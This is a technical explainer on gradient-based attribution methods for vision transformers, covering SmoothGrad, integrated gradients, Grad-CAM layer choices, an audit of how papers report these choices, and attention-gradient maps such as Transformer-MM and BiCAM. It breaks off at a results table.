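Integrated gradients deals with slopes that vanish. SmoothGrad deals with slopes that change erratically. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), who introduced it in *SmoothGrad*, tracked the gradient at one pixel while moving an image a distance too small to see. The classification stayed correct throughout, but the gradient fluctuated strongly. They therefore average the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

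SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For the CNN they studied, a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. Using 50 copies again takes about 50 times as much computation as one gradient. They also apply SmoothGrad to integrated gradients, which would take 2,500 passes with 50 copies and 50 steps.

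With enough noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad's average gradient equals the gradient of the average score over noisy images, so it describes a blurred version of the score function. This is useful if the fluctuations that blurring removes are meaningless, but Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy map may describe the network accurately. They judged the improvement by eye, so their evidence mostly shows that the smoothed maps look plausible. *AdaptGrad* (2024) also attributes some of the remaining noise to SmoothGrad, because adding noise pushes some pixel values outside their valid range.

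SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation. In the example above, with σ = 0.2, only about 1 in 5,000 noisy copies of (1, 1) lands where f still has a slope. With 50 copies, both scores will almost always be exactly zero.

A patch score depends on whether the gradient vectors are averaged before or after taking their lengths. If a gradient flips between (3, −3) and (−3, 3) from one copy to the next, averaging the vectors and then taking the length gives about zero. Averaging the lengths gives 4.24, so the fluctuations stay in the map.

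### The shift argument

Both methods average gradients of the chosen output, so neither resolves Srinivas and Fleuret's objection that adding the same function to every class score changes the gradients but not the probabilities. This change is easy to make in a vision transformer. If a is the class token after the final LayerNorm and wₖ is the weight vector for class k, then the class score is wₖ · a plus a constant. Adding one vector v to every wₖ adds v · a to every score.

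Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) constructed two such final layers in *How to Probe*. They tested each layer's maps on grids of images from different classes, measuring what share of the positive evidence for a class fell on the image of that class. One layer scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%, although their predictions were identical. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a similar alteration to VGG19, an older CNN. After the change, heatmaps based on class scores highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while heatmaps based on probabilities were the same as before.

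These deliberately constructed examples prove that the problem can occur, but ordinary training limits it, at least in the last layer. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for wₖ is (pₖ − tₖ)a, where tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The pₖ and the tₖ each add up to 1, so these gradients add up to zero across classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never moves the average of the weight vectors, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Optimisers that rescale each weight's update separately can move it somewhat. Subtracting the average from every wₖ after training doesn't change the predictions, and each class score then measures, up to a constant, how far the class is above the average of all classes.

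Srinivas and Fleuret have a different explanation for why ordinary gradients look sensible. They read exp(s_c) as an unnormalised estimate of how likely the image is among images of class c. The gradient then shows what would make the image more typical of class c, which needn't be what separates that class from others. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that pushed this implicit estimate towards the real distribution of images. Their gradients were better at finding pixels that could be replaced without hurting accuracy. Pushing the estimate the other way made the gradients worse at this.

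Gradients from the improved networks also found the pixels unimportant to an ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. This suggests that a gradient map may partly describe the images rather than the classifier. But networks trained only to have small gradients showed the same benefit, so smoothness may be the cause. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend not using class-score gradients for interpretation, or else using them only with networks trained in one of these two ways.

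A less drastic reply is to explain the difference between two class scores, as *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) does. One of the targets in *DiffGradCAM* (2025) extends this to all the rivals at once. Leaving out a constant, it is

s_c − log Σ_{k≠c} exp(s_k) = log(p_c / (1 − p_c))

Its gradient is a weighted average of ∇s_c − ∇s_k over the rivals, with weights p_k / (1 − p_c) that add up to 1. Unlike the gradient of the probability or its logarithm, it doesn't automatically shrink to zero as p_c approaches 1. This makes it a good choice for confident predictions when no single rival stands out.

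Another option is to train the final layer with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Adding the same amount to every class score then changes the predictions, so training can penalise this shift. Gairola and colleagues found that binary cross-entropy gave more class-specific maps than ordinary cross-entropy on the same frozen network, for both CNNs and vision transformers. They suspect the reason is that ordinary cross-entropy leaves the shift unconstrained, though the two losses also differ in other ways.

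Gradients are still sensitive to very small ripples in the output. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding ε sin(mx) to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10. Averaging gradients reduces this effect. With a single input variable, completeness means that the ripple can change the integrated-gradients score by at most 0.002.

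### The impossibility theorems

However, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models such as neural networks, methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

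A case with one input shows how this can happen. Compare

F(x) = x and G(x) = 4x − 3x²

at x = 1, with baseline 0. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both cases. But increasing x slightly raises F and lowers G, since their slopes are 1 and −2. Suppose someone sees the score of 1 and answers "the output will rise" with probability q. They will be right with probability q for F and 1 − q for G. These always add up to 1, just as they would if the person ignored the score and tossed a coin.

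Linearity extends the problem to models with more inputs. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that if a complete method also gives zero to inputs that never matter, its score for a function of one input depends only on the function's values at the two endpoints. If the model is a sum of such functions, linearity makes the same true of every score, so the scores don't reflect what the model does between the endpoints or just beyond them.

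One reply is that the score of 1 correctly gives the contribution of x relative to the baseline, and the mistake is to read it as a slope. The plain gradient distinguishes F from G, although it fails on the saturation example, where integrated gradients succeeds. So the theorem is a strong objection to using a contribution map to predict the effect of a small edit to the image, but a weak objection to using the map to divide up a score difference.

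Another reply is that trained networks aren't arbitrary functions. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs. If we know only that the model is differentiable, even the plain gradient is uninformative, because a function with a given slope at one point can do almost anything a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if we know that the model's gradients and curvature are low enough. For G, whose second derivative is −6 everywhere, the slope at x = 1 predicts a drop of 0.2 when x increases by 0.1, and the curvature limits the error to 0.03. The real drop is 0.23.

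Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave images to future work. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that complete, linear methods stay close to gradient × (input − baseline) when curvature is low, but their bound on the difference grows with the number of inputs. A ViT-B/16 has 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers in its patch embeddings, so the bound isn't very informative unless the curvature is tiny.

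*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking of strongly correlated features can't be both faithful to each model and stable across models if it has to put every feature in order. The proof was checked in the proof assistant Lean. Equally good models may rely on different features from the correlated group, so a ranking that is right for one will be wrong for another. Neighbouring patches are often strongly correlated, which is a reason not to read one classifier's ranking as a fact about the task.

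Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. This is practical for questions about single patches, since covering each of the 196 patches in turn takes 196 forward passes. But covering patches one at a time misses the two interchangeable signs of disease, and testing every pair would take 19,110 forward passes.

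## Choosing the layer and the activations: Grad-CAM on a vision transformer

The gradients so far have gone back to the patch embeddings, before the first block. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a later layer, where the tokens already contain much of what the network has computed about the image. It was designed for convolutional networks, and using it on a vision transformer requires several choices that the original method didn't need.

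### Grad-CAM in a convolutional network

A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, one for each of its learned filters. Each grid, or channel, records how strongly its filter responds at each position in the image. Let Aᵢₖ be the value of channel k at position i, N the number of positions and S the class score. *Grad-CAM* gives each channel one weight, which is its average gradient over all positions:

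αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂S/∂Aᵢₖ

It then scores each position by adding up the channel values there with these weights:

rᵢ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵢₖ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues used it because they wanted to show only evidence for the class, and their maps located objects less well without it. They chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to best balance meaningful content, which builds up with depth, and spatial detail, which the fully connected layers after it lose. When they moved to shallower layers of a ResNet, a very deep kind of CNN, the maps became much worse at distinguishing classes.

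The averaging comes from an older method called class activation mapping, or CAM. It works only for networks that average each channel over all positions and then apply one linear layer, so that

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢₖ

The gradient for channel k is then wₖ/N at every position, and averaging identical numbers loses nothing.

### What averaging can erase

In other networks, a channel's gradient can differ from one position to the next. Suppose a channel has gradient +1 at one position and −1 at another, with activations of 2 and 3. The average gradient is zero, so the channel contributes nothing to the Grad-CAM map, although it affects the class score at both positions.

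Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose multiplying each activation by the gradient at its own position instead:

rᵢ = Σₖ (∂S/∂Aᵢₖ) Aᵢₖ

HiResCAM, as they call this, gives the two positions scores of 2 and −3. (Setting negative scores to zero for display would still hide the second one.)

Averaging the gradients can also highlight the wrong place. If the gradients at two positions are 1 and 0 and the activations are 1 and 4, the average gradient is 0.5, and Grad-CAM scores the positions 0.5 and 2. The second position gets the higher score even though the class score doesn't respond to small changes there. HiResCAM scores the same positions 1 and 0.

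For a CNN that ends in a single fully connected layer, Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer is exact. The class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a constant, and HiResCAM adds up the terms for each position. This is the linear case, in which gradient × input is always right. The proof doesn't carry over to a vision transformer, where even the last block contains attention, LayerNorm and a nonlinear feedforward step.

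The effect of the averaging depends on the network. On the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC 2012, Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM often highlighted larger, rounder areas than HiResCAM. In one example, Grad-CAM suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had contributed. But *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which turns computer programs into images and classifies them with a CNN, found only negligible differences between the two methods. A network that averages each channel just before its final linear layer would produce this result automatically.

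### From channels to tokens

In a vision transformer, the embedding dimensions take the place of channels and the patches take the place of positions. If Fᵢ is the vector for patch i at the chosen layer and gᵢ is the gradient of the class score there, Grad-CAM becomes

rᵢ = ReLU(ḡ · Fᵢ)

where ḡ is the average of the 196 patch gradients. HiResCAM is gᵢ · Fᵢ, which is simply gradient × embedding at a later layer. The two methods differ only in whether each patch uses its own gradient or shares the average.

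Wall and colleagues object that Grad-CAM assumes each channel stands for a meaningful visual pattern, which may not be true of an embedding dimension. This matters less than it may seem because the score is a dot product, so rotating the 768 axes would rotate the tokens and gradients together and leave every score the same. A more practical difference is that the original method's channels have passed through a ReLU, so zero means that the filter didn't respond. A token's entries can be positive or negative, and zero has no such meaning.

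The code has to drop the class token before putting the scores back onto the patch grid. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a guide with example code, does this for a model with 145 tokens, which leaves a 12 by 12 grid. Two mistakes produce no error message. Dropping the last token instead of the first shifts every score by one patch, and filling the grid by columns flips the map along its diagonal.

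### Six places in every block

A CNN layer has an obvious set of channels to read, but a transformer block has several candidates. Wall and colleagues list six and number them F1 to F6 in order of computation. The last column of the table applies to a ViT-B/16 that predicts from the class token alone.

| Place | What it contains | Size | Gradient at the patch tokens in the last block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
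| F1 | Tokens after the first LayerNorm | 197 × 768 | Usually nonzero |
| F2 | Attention weights | 197 × 197 per head | Zero, except in the class token's row |
| F3 | Each head's output | 197 × 64 per head | Zero |
| F4 | Tokens after the second LayerNorm | 197 × 768 | Zero |
| F5 | Output of the feedforward part | 197 × 768 | Zero |
| F6 | Output of the whole block | 197 × 768 | Zero |

They also mention using the tokens between the two halves of the block, after the first residual addition, but consider this choice unusual.

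F1 is a common choice, and the popular pytorch-grad-cam library uses it. By F1 in the twelfth block, every token has been through 11 rounds of attention. Wall and colleagues describe F1 as a place where attention has not yet mixed information between patches, but that is true only in the first block.

There are also two ways to form the weights. One is to average the gradient over the patches, as above. The other is to use the gradient at the class token:

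rᵢ = ReLU(g_CLS · Fᵢ)

In this version, the vector g_CLS shows which changes to the class token would raise the class score, so rᵢ measures how far the patch's token points in that direction. A patch can score highly because its token resembles features the classifier uses for that class, even if the patch has no effect on the prediction.

Six places, 12 layers and two weightings give 144 maps for one prediction. The number grows for F2 and F3, where the software also has to combine 12 heads and can do so in more than one way. If two heads give a patch scores of 2 and −3, adding them before the ReLU gives 0, but applying the ReLU to each head first gives 2.

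Wall and colleagues drew such maps for a ViT-B/16 that had correctly classified a photo of a soft-coated wheaten terrier. Some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like the maps that highlighted the dog, but with the colours inverted. Maps from the middle layers often looked more plausible than those from the last. This is only one image, and they didn't test which maps were faithful, but it shows that someone with a preferred conclusion could probably find a map to support it.

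### Blank maps in the last block

The zeros in the table, like the empty map at the output of the last block, occur because nothing uses the patch tokens any more. The zeros already begin at F3, because no later step moves information between tokens, and averaging these zeros gives a blank map.

Weighting by the class token's gradient avoids the blank map but doesn't solve the problem. At F6 in the last block, g_CLS isn't zero, so the patches get scores and the heatmap looks normal, but replacing all 196 patch tokens at that point with random numbers would leave the prediction unchanged. Cheng et al. (2025), who propose another method, GradToken, describe the last layer's patch tokens as untrained. The weights that process these tokens are trained, because the class token passes through the same weights, but the classification loss doesn't reward useful patch tokens at that point.

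The *cam visualization* guide for MMPretrain, a software toolbox for image classifiers, warns against using the last block's output for this reason. Its vision transformer example uses `backbone.layers.11.ln1`. Layers are numbered from zero, so this is F1 in the twelfth block, the last place where whole patch tokens can still influence the class token.

Chefer and colleagues got the same zeros when they needed a Grad-CAM baseline for *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Wall and colleagues report that Chefer's group avoided the problem by using the class token's part of the last attention layer, which is closest to F2, and called this the best approach they had found. The workaround is reasonable, but a method that outperforms it may not outperform other versions of Grad-CAM.

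The zeros disappear in models that average the patch tokens to make a prediction. If the model takes this average right after the final LayerNorm and then applies a linear layer, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at that LayerNorm's output are identical up to a constant factor, as they are for the CNNs that CAM was built for.

### Gradient × token at the last attention layer

Averaging has a particular effect at F1 in the last block. Consider a single attention head and let nᵢ be patch i's token after the first LayerNorm. The class token receives a sum of the values of all tokens, weighted by its attention aᵢ to each one. If the attention weights stay fixed, the gradient at nᵢ is aᵢv, where v is the same vector for every patch. The two methods then give, before any ReLU,

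Grad-CAM: ā (v · nᵢ)

HiResCAM: aᵢ (v · nᵢ)

where ā is the average attention to a patch. Since ā is the same for every patch, it disappears when the software rescales the map. So Grad-CAM ignores how much attention each patch actually receives. Two patches with the same value of v · nᵢ get the same score even if one has an attention weight of 0.0001 and the other 0.05, although the second then adds 500 times as much to the class score. With 12 heads, each head has its own v and its own average, but the same thing happens within each one.

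Changing nᵢ also changes the attention weights themselves, because it changes the patch's key. This adds a second part to the gradient,

aᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) k

where sᵢ = v · nᵢ, s̄ is the average of these values over all 197 tokens weighted by attention, and k is again the same vector for every patch. The factors aᵢ(sᵢ − s̄) are positive for patches that support the class more than average and negative for those that support it less, and over all 197 tokens they add up to exactly zero. Averaging over the patches therefore removes this part almost completely, leaving only what is needed to balance the class token's own term. This is the cancellation of +1 and −1 from before, and here the structure of attention guarantees it.

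Brocki and colleagues use each patch's own gradient at this location. Their class-discriminative attention map, or CDAM, is gᵢ · nᵢ with the sign kept, which makes it HiResCAM at F1 in the last block. They observed that patches with zero attention always got a score of zero. This follows from the two formulas, since both parts of the gradient contain the factor aᵢ.

They also report far better results with tokens taken after LayerNorm than before it. LayerNorm ignores the length of its input (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), so doubling a token before LayerNorm doesn't change the output. In the last block, a patch's token can affect the class score only through this LayerNorm. Gradient × token measures how fast the score changes as the token's length changes but its direction stays the same, so before LayerNorm it is practically zero for every patch. In earlier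 blocks, the residual addition also carries the token forward without normalising it, so the product need not be zero.

To test whether the maps depend on the chosen class, Brocki and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that contain several labelled objects. They blurred each photograph in the order given by a map for one object and measured the effect on that object's class score. They then repeated this with a map for a different object in the same photograph, measuring the same class score. If a method's maps don't depend on the class, the difference between the two results is zero. The difference was 0 for plain attention maps, 293 for the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues, 681 for Grad-CAM and 739 for CDAM.

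CDAM's maps were also more compact, with 88% of pixels scoring below 5% of the maximum, compared with 54% for Grad-CAM. This count includes every negative score, however large, so it doesn't show that 88% of the pixels were irrelevant.

Two variants apply SmoothGrad and integrated gradients to the tokens that enter the last block. Smooth CDAM averages over 50 noisy copies of the tokens and raised the class-sensitivity result to 823. Integrated CDAM follows a path from all-zero tokens in 50 steps. Its scores are complete, but only with respect to the tokens entering the last block. Both variants take less compute than the ordinary versions because the image passes through the earlier blocks only once. For a network with 12 blocks, 50 runs of the last one take about as much compute as four runs of the whole network.

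The gradient can also start from something other than a class score. Brocki and colleagues averaged the final class tokens of ten pictures of stripes and used the similarity to this average as the target. The resulting map highlighted the body of a zebra but not that of a cheetah. A target like this can be used to examine a network with no classifier attached.

CDAM's main limitation, which Brocki and colleagues acknowledge, is that it explains only the last block and the classifier. It scores tokens that have already exchanged information 11 times, so a high score at one position doesn't prove that the pixels there mattered.

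### Adding up the layers

Choosing a single layer is hard to justify, so some methods combine several. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, compute a map at the input of every block and add the maps together. They call this PLUS. If Aₗ is the map from the block numbered l, and the L blocks are numbered from zero,

PLUS = A₀ + A₁ + … + A_{L−1}

SkipPLUS starts the sum halfway through the network, at l = L/2, rounded up. For a 12-block network, it adds the maps from the last six blocks. Any method, including gradient × token, can supply the maps if it can start from an intermediate layer. CAT, an earlier method for transformers, is PLUS with gradient × token.

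The reason for skipping the early blocks is empirical. Maps made with DecompX, a method from language models that tracks each token's share of the later vectors, were noisy when they started in the first few blocks, and starting later helped a lot. Mehri and colleagues tried dropping the early blocks one at a time and found two good starting points, the first block and the middle one. They also argue against rescaling the maps to give early layers more influence, as the related method LayerCAM does for CNNs, because in a vision transformer this would amplify the noise.

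The idea was tested on three vision transformers, two trained on ImageNet and one on bone X-rays, using patch removal and object outlines. DecompX with SkipPLUS came first in every test except the insertion test on the largest network, EVA Large, where PLUS with an attention-weighted version of gradient × token did best. Adding layers didn't improve every method, but it rarely did much harm. SkipPLUS is therefore a sensible default, though the middle block may not be the right starting point for a differently trained network.

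A summed map is also harder to interpret. Every layer's map describes the same class score, so the sum counts the same evidence several times. If each of six maps were complete, their total would be six times the score difference that each one explains. Dividing by six fixes the total, but the result still mixes attributions to tokens at six different layers. With gradient × token, when the classifier uses only the class token, the map at the input of the last block is practically zero because of LayerNorm, so SkipPLUS on a 12-block network effectively adds five maps instead of six.

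### The 2026 audit

In August 2026, Wall and colleagues published an audit of how researchers describe these choices. They searched Google Scholar on 17 April 2026 for papers from 2021 onwards that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept only those available from three open sources (the Computer Vision Foundation's archive, the NeurIPS proceedings and the journal *IEEE Access*), which left about 550. They screened these by hand, added earlier works that some of them relied on, and read the final 175 papers in full.

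Of the 175 papers, 101 (58%) cited only Grad-CAM or related methods built for convolutional networks. Another 26 (15%) justified the adaptation to transformers or explicitly relied on a work that did. A further 18 mentioned such a work but did not make clear whether they had used its method, 17 cited only the pytorch-grad-cam code, and 13 cited nothing for Grad-CAM.

Of the 26 papers that did better, half each use a distinct adaptation, and the other half borrowed one of these 13. Eight papers followed the most popular one, which came from ALBEF, a model for images and text. Six of the adaptations use token features, and seven use attention weights, usually multiplying them directly by their gradients. Even among these 13, Wall and colleagues found five that didn't give the exact location of the activations.

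One of them, for a classifier of lung nodules, shows why it matters where the activations are taken. It computes one weight per patch by averaging the gradient over the embedding dimensions instead of over the patches. As with mean pooling at the patch embeddings, this average is exactly zero at the input of every block in a standard vision transformer, so the method can work only if the activations come from somewhere else, such as the output of a LayerNorm. The formula that Wall and colleagues quote then sums the weighted tokens over all patches, which produces a list of feature values instead of a map. The code must do something different, but a reader can't tell what.

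The audit covers only three main sources and uses broad definitions, so "Grad-CAM" includes about seven relatives and "vision transformer" includes hybrids with convolutional layers. It also relies on what the papers report and cite. Some of the 101 may come with code that settles every detail, so 58% of the maps are not necessarily impossible to reproduce. Wall and colleagues also say they didn't test faithfulness, and a fully documented map can still be wrong.

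In 135 of the papers, the maps were only illustrations. In the other 40, they were part of the method or of a quantitative analysis, so an undocumented choice could change the results as well as a figure.

### What to report

Wall and colleagues ask authors to specify the layer, the type of activation, the target of the gradient, the treatment of extra tokens, every averaging step, and how the scores return to the image. Citing the original Grad-CAM paper covers none of the choices specific to transformers. Citing a code library isn't enough either, unless the authors also give the settings they used. A complete description fits in a small table, such as this one for a ViT-B/16:

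| Detail | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Model | ViT-B/16, with the exact checkpoint |
| Target | Score of the predicted class, before softmax |
| Activations | Output of the first LayerNorm in block 12, counting from 1 |
| Weights | Gradient averaged over the 196 patch tokens |
| Extra tokens | Class token left out of both the average and the map |
| Combination | Sum over 768 dimensions, then negative scores set to zero |
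| Heads and layers | One layer; no separate treatment of heads |
| Grid | 14 by 14, row by row, enlarged to 224 by 224 with bilinear interpolation |
| Scaling | Min-max for each image, with the original minimum and maximum |
| Software | Library, version and any settings changed from the default |

A description of Grad-CAM on a vision transformer has to specify exactly which activations and weights it uses. For example, Brocki and colleagues describe their Grad-CAM baseline as sending gradients back to the outputs of the final attention layer. Averaging those gradients over patches, as is usual, would give a blank map, because their classifier reads only the class token. Their Grad-CAM scored well in the class-sensitivity test, so the code presumably took gradients at a different location or used different weights.

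It also helps if researchers explain how they chose the layer. Picking it after looking at the maps favours whichever candidate gives a plausible map, and among 144 candidates there will often be one. To avoid most of this problem, researchers can choose the layer on a separate set of images, using a test that doesn't depend on how the maps look, and then keep it fixed.

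## Weighting attention by gradients

A vision transformer's attention weights can be drawn as a map over the patches, but this map is a weak explanation of a class score, even though it often looks sensible. In the last block, each head's attention matrix has a row for the class token, with one positive weight for every patch. Averaging these rows over the heads gives the map without a backward pass.

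### What attention weights leave out

The network computes its attention weights before any class score, so the attention map for a photo of an elephant and a zebra is the same whichever animal's score is being explained. A patch with a high weight may even lower the class's score.

The weights also don't reflect the value vectors of the attended tokens. In each head, the class token receives the sum of aⱼvⱼ over all tokens, where aⱼ is its attention to token j and vⱼ is that token's value vector. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) points out that a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 20 adds a vector of length 2, twice as long as the vector added by a weight of 1 on a value of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight. This accounts for the vector's size but not its direction, and a long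 vector can raise the class score, lower it or affect only other classes.

A token may also carry information that has little to do with its own patch. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the final classification layer of a ViT-B/32 to the patch tokens leaving the last block. The correct class ranked first for 72% of the tokens on the object and 56% of those on the background. High attention to a background patch's token may therefore bring in information about the object.

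Text models provide more direct evidence. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put very little attention on certain words while still relying on them heavily. The attention weights misled people who saw them.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to fix a different problem, which is that one layer's weights don't show where the attended tokens got their information. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention matrices of all heads in block l to get Āₗ, and mix in the identity matrix I to represent the residual addition:

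Âₗ = ½Āₗ + ½I

They then multiply these matrices across all L blocks:

R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁

The class token's row of R contains the patch scores. Each score is the sum of the contributions from all paths between the patch and the class token, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Suppose the class token attends to patch A with weight 0.4 in the second block, and A attends to patch B with weight 0.3 in the first. With both weights halved, this path adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 to B's score.

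Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded the change in the predicted probability. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger sentiment model, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for the last layer's attention and 0.13 for rollout.

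The formula treats a block as adding a weighted average of the tokens to each token, which leaves out the value and output matrices, LayerNorm and the feedforward part. The weight of one half on the residual addition is also a guess. *AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that about three times as much information in BERT flows through the residual connections as through attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the tokens change.

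*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout closely reflects how the network routes information, but acknowledges that it isn't tied to any class. The entries in each row of R are also non-negative and sum to one, so a patch's score can be small but never negative.

### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Chefer and colleagues bring the class back in with their 2021 method, which later papers call Transformer-MM, TransMM or GenAtt. It replaces the plain average over heads with

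Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here A is one head's attention matrix, ∇A is the gradient of the class score with respect to the entries of A, ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative products to zero.

The gradient also takes account of what the tokens carry. If u is the gradient of the class score at the head's output for the class token, then

∂S/∂aⱼ = u · vⱼ

A long value vector gives a large gradient, and one that points away from the class direction gives a negative gradient. The product aⱼ(u · vⱼ) estimates how much the class score would fall if aⱼ were set to zero and the other weights stayed the same. Like gradient × embedding, it is a linear estimate of a large change.

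Here is an example with two heads and two patches:

| | Patch A | Patch B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head 1: attention | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Head 1: gradient | −1 | 0.5 |
| Head 1: product | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Head 2: attention | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Head 2: gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Head 2: product | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Mean attention | **0.55** | 0.45 |
| Negatives dropped, then averaged | 0.3 | **0.4** |
| Averaged, then negatives dropped | 0 | **0.4** |

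Mean attention favours A, mostly because of head 1, where attending to A lowers the class score. Gradient weighting favours B.

The order of the last two steps matters a lot for A. Chefer and colleagues drop negatives first, so A loses the −0.8 from head 1, keeps the 0.6 from head 2, and averages 0.3. If the averaging comes first, A's mean is −0.1, which becomes 0 when negatives are dropped. Ignoring A would raise the class score by 0.2, according to the linear estimate for both heads together. Transformer-MM still gives A three quarters of B's score, so its map is better read as showing which patches support the class in at least one head than as showing each patch's net effect.

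The patch ranking can also depend on an arbitrary zero point for the gradients. Adding the same vector c to every value in a head adds exactly c to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to one. Changing the bias of the next linear layer can cancel this, leaving the network's predictions the same for every image. But every gradient in the class token's row still changes by u · c. If this lowers both of head 2's gradients by 1, they become 1 and 0. The averages are then 0.15 for A and 0.05 for B, which reverses their ranking.

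This is a constructed case, like the shifted class scores earlier, so it doesn't show how much ordinary maps are affected. But it means the sign of gradient × attention has no absolute meaning. Taking the gradient before the softmax avoids the problem, because that gradient depends on the difference between each token and the attention-weighted average, and both shift by the same amount.

### Accumulating over layers

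Transformer-MM starts with R = I and updates it at each block:

R ← R + ĀR

The patch scores are again in the class token's row. For two blocks, this gives

R = I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₂Ā₁

The single matrices represent direct attention from the class token to a patch, and the product represents attention that goes through another token. The rows need not sum to one, so one patch's score can rise without another's falling.

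The two-step term is hard to interpret because each of the two matrices multiplied in it already contains a gradient of the final class score. Multiplying the class score by 3 therefore multiplies the direct terms by 3 but the two-step term by 9. If patch A has a direct score of 0.3, and patch B has a direct score of 0.2 plus a two-step score of 0.05, A ranks higher, at 0.3 to 0.25. After the class score is tripled, B ranks higher, at 1.05 to 0.9. Explaining the class probability p_c instead of its logarithm multiplies every gradient by p_c, so it can reorder the patches in the same way.

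Chefer and colleagues note that the gradients typically make the accumulated values small. If so, the direct terms dominate, and the map is close to a simple sum of the class token's rows over all layers. This may be why several later methods do well with sums in place of the matrix products.

The method needs only the attention matrices and one backward pass. For a ViT-B/16, the matrices contain about 5.6 million weights, each with a gradient. Fast attention code often doesn't store these matrices, so users may have to switch it off first. In Chefer and colleagues' patch-removal tests, Transformer-MM beat rollout and came close to their 2020 method.

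### Softer attention and signed maps

Mehri and colleagues argue in *LibraGrad* that correcting the gradients makes it unnecessary to combine them with attention. Other researchers have kept the combination and changed its parts.

AttCAT multiplies gradient × token by the attention weights at every block, averages over heads and sums over blocks, keeping the sign. Qiang and colleagues tested it only on text models such as BERT, and it loses something when applied to vision transformers. It uses each block's output tokens, and in a ViT-B/16 that classifies from the class token alone, gradient × token is practically zero at the outputs of the last two blocks.

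AG-CAM computes its attention weights by passing each match score through a sigmoid instead of a softmax. Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, argue that softmax exaggerates the largest match scores, which can produce bright spots on a plain background. For match scores of 4 and 2, softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12, while the sigmoid gives 0.98 and 0.88. AG-CAM then multiplies the sigmoid values by the positive part of the gradient and sums the results over all heads and layers.

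AG-CAM's sigmoid weights are not the ones the network used. Match scores of 0 and −2 give the same softmax weights as 4 and 2, but the sigmoids are 0.50 and 0.12 for the first pair and 0.98 and 0.88 for the second. AG-CAM can therefore give different maps for the same computation.

BiCAM, from March 2026, keeps the evidence against the class. For each patch j, Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, add up

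a′ⱼ(u · vⱼ)

over all heads and the last two thirds of the blocks, without dropping negatives anywhere. Since u · vⱼ is the gradient at the attention weight, this is gradient × attention with its sign, apart from a′ⱼ, a softened version of the weight. In their example with an elephant and a zebra, asking about "tusker" colours the elephant as support and the zebra as evidence against, and asking about "zebra" reverses the colours.

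The softening halves the match scores before the softmax, which can change the sign that BiCAM is meant to preserve. In the two-head example, head 1's weights become 0.67 and 0.33, head 2's become 0.40 and 0.60, and patch A's total changes from −0.2 to about +0.12. Su and Luo caution that a negative score describes the effect of a tiny change, not what would happen if the patch were absent.

They tested the maps on ImageNet by removing patches in both orders. Their score is the area under the prediction curve when the least important patches go first, minus the area when the most important go first:

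| Method | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiCAM | **0.548** | 0.165 | **0.382** |
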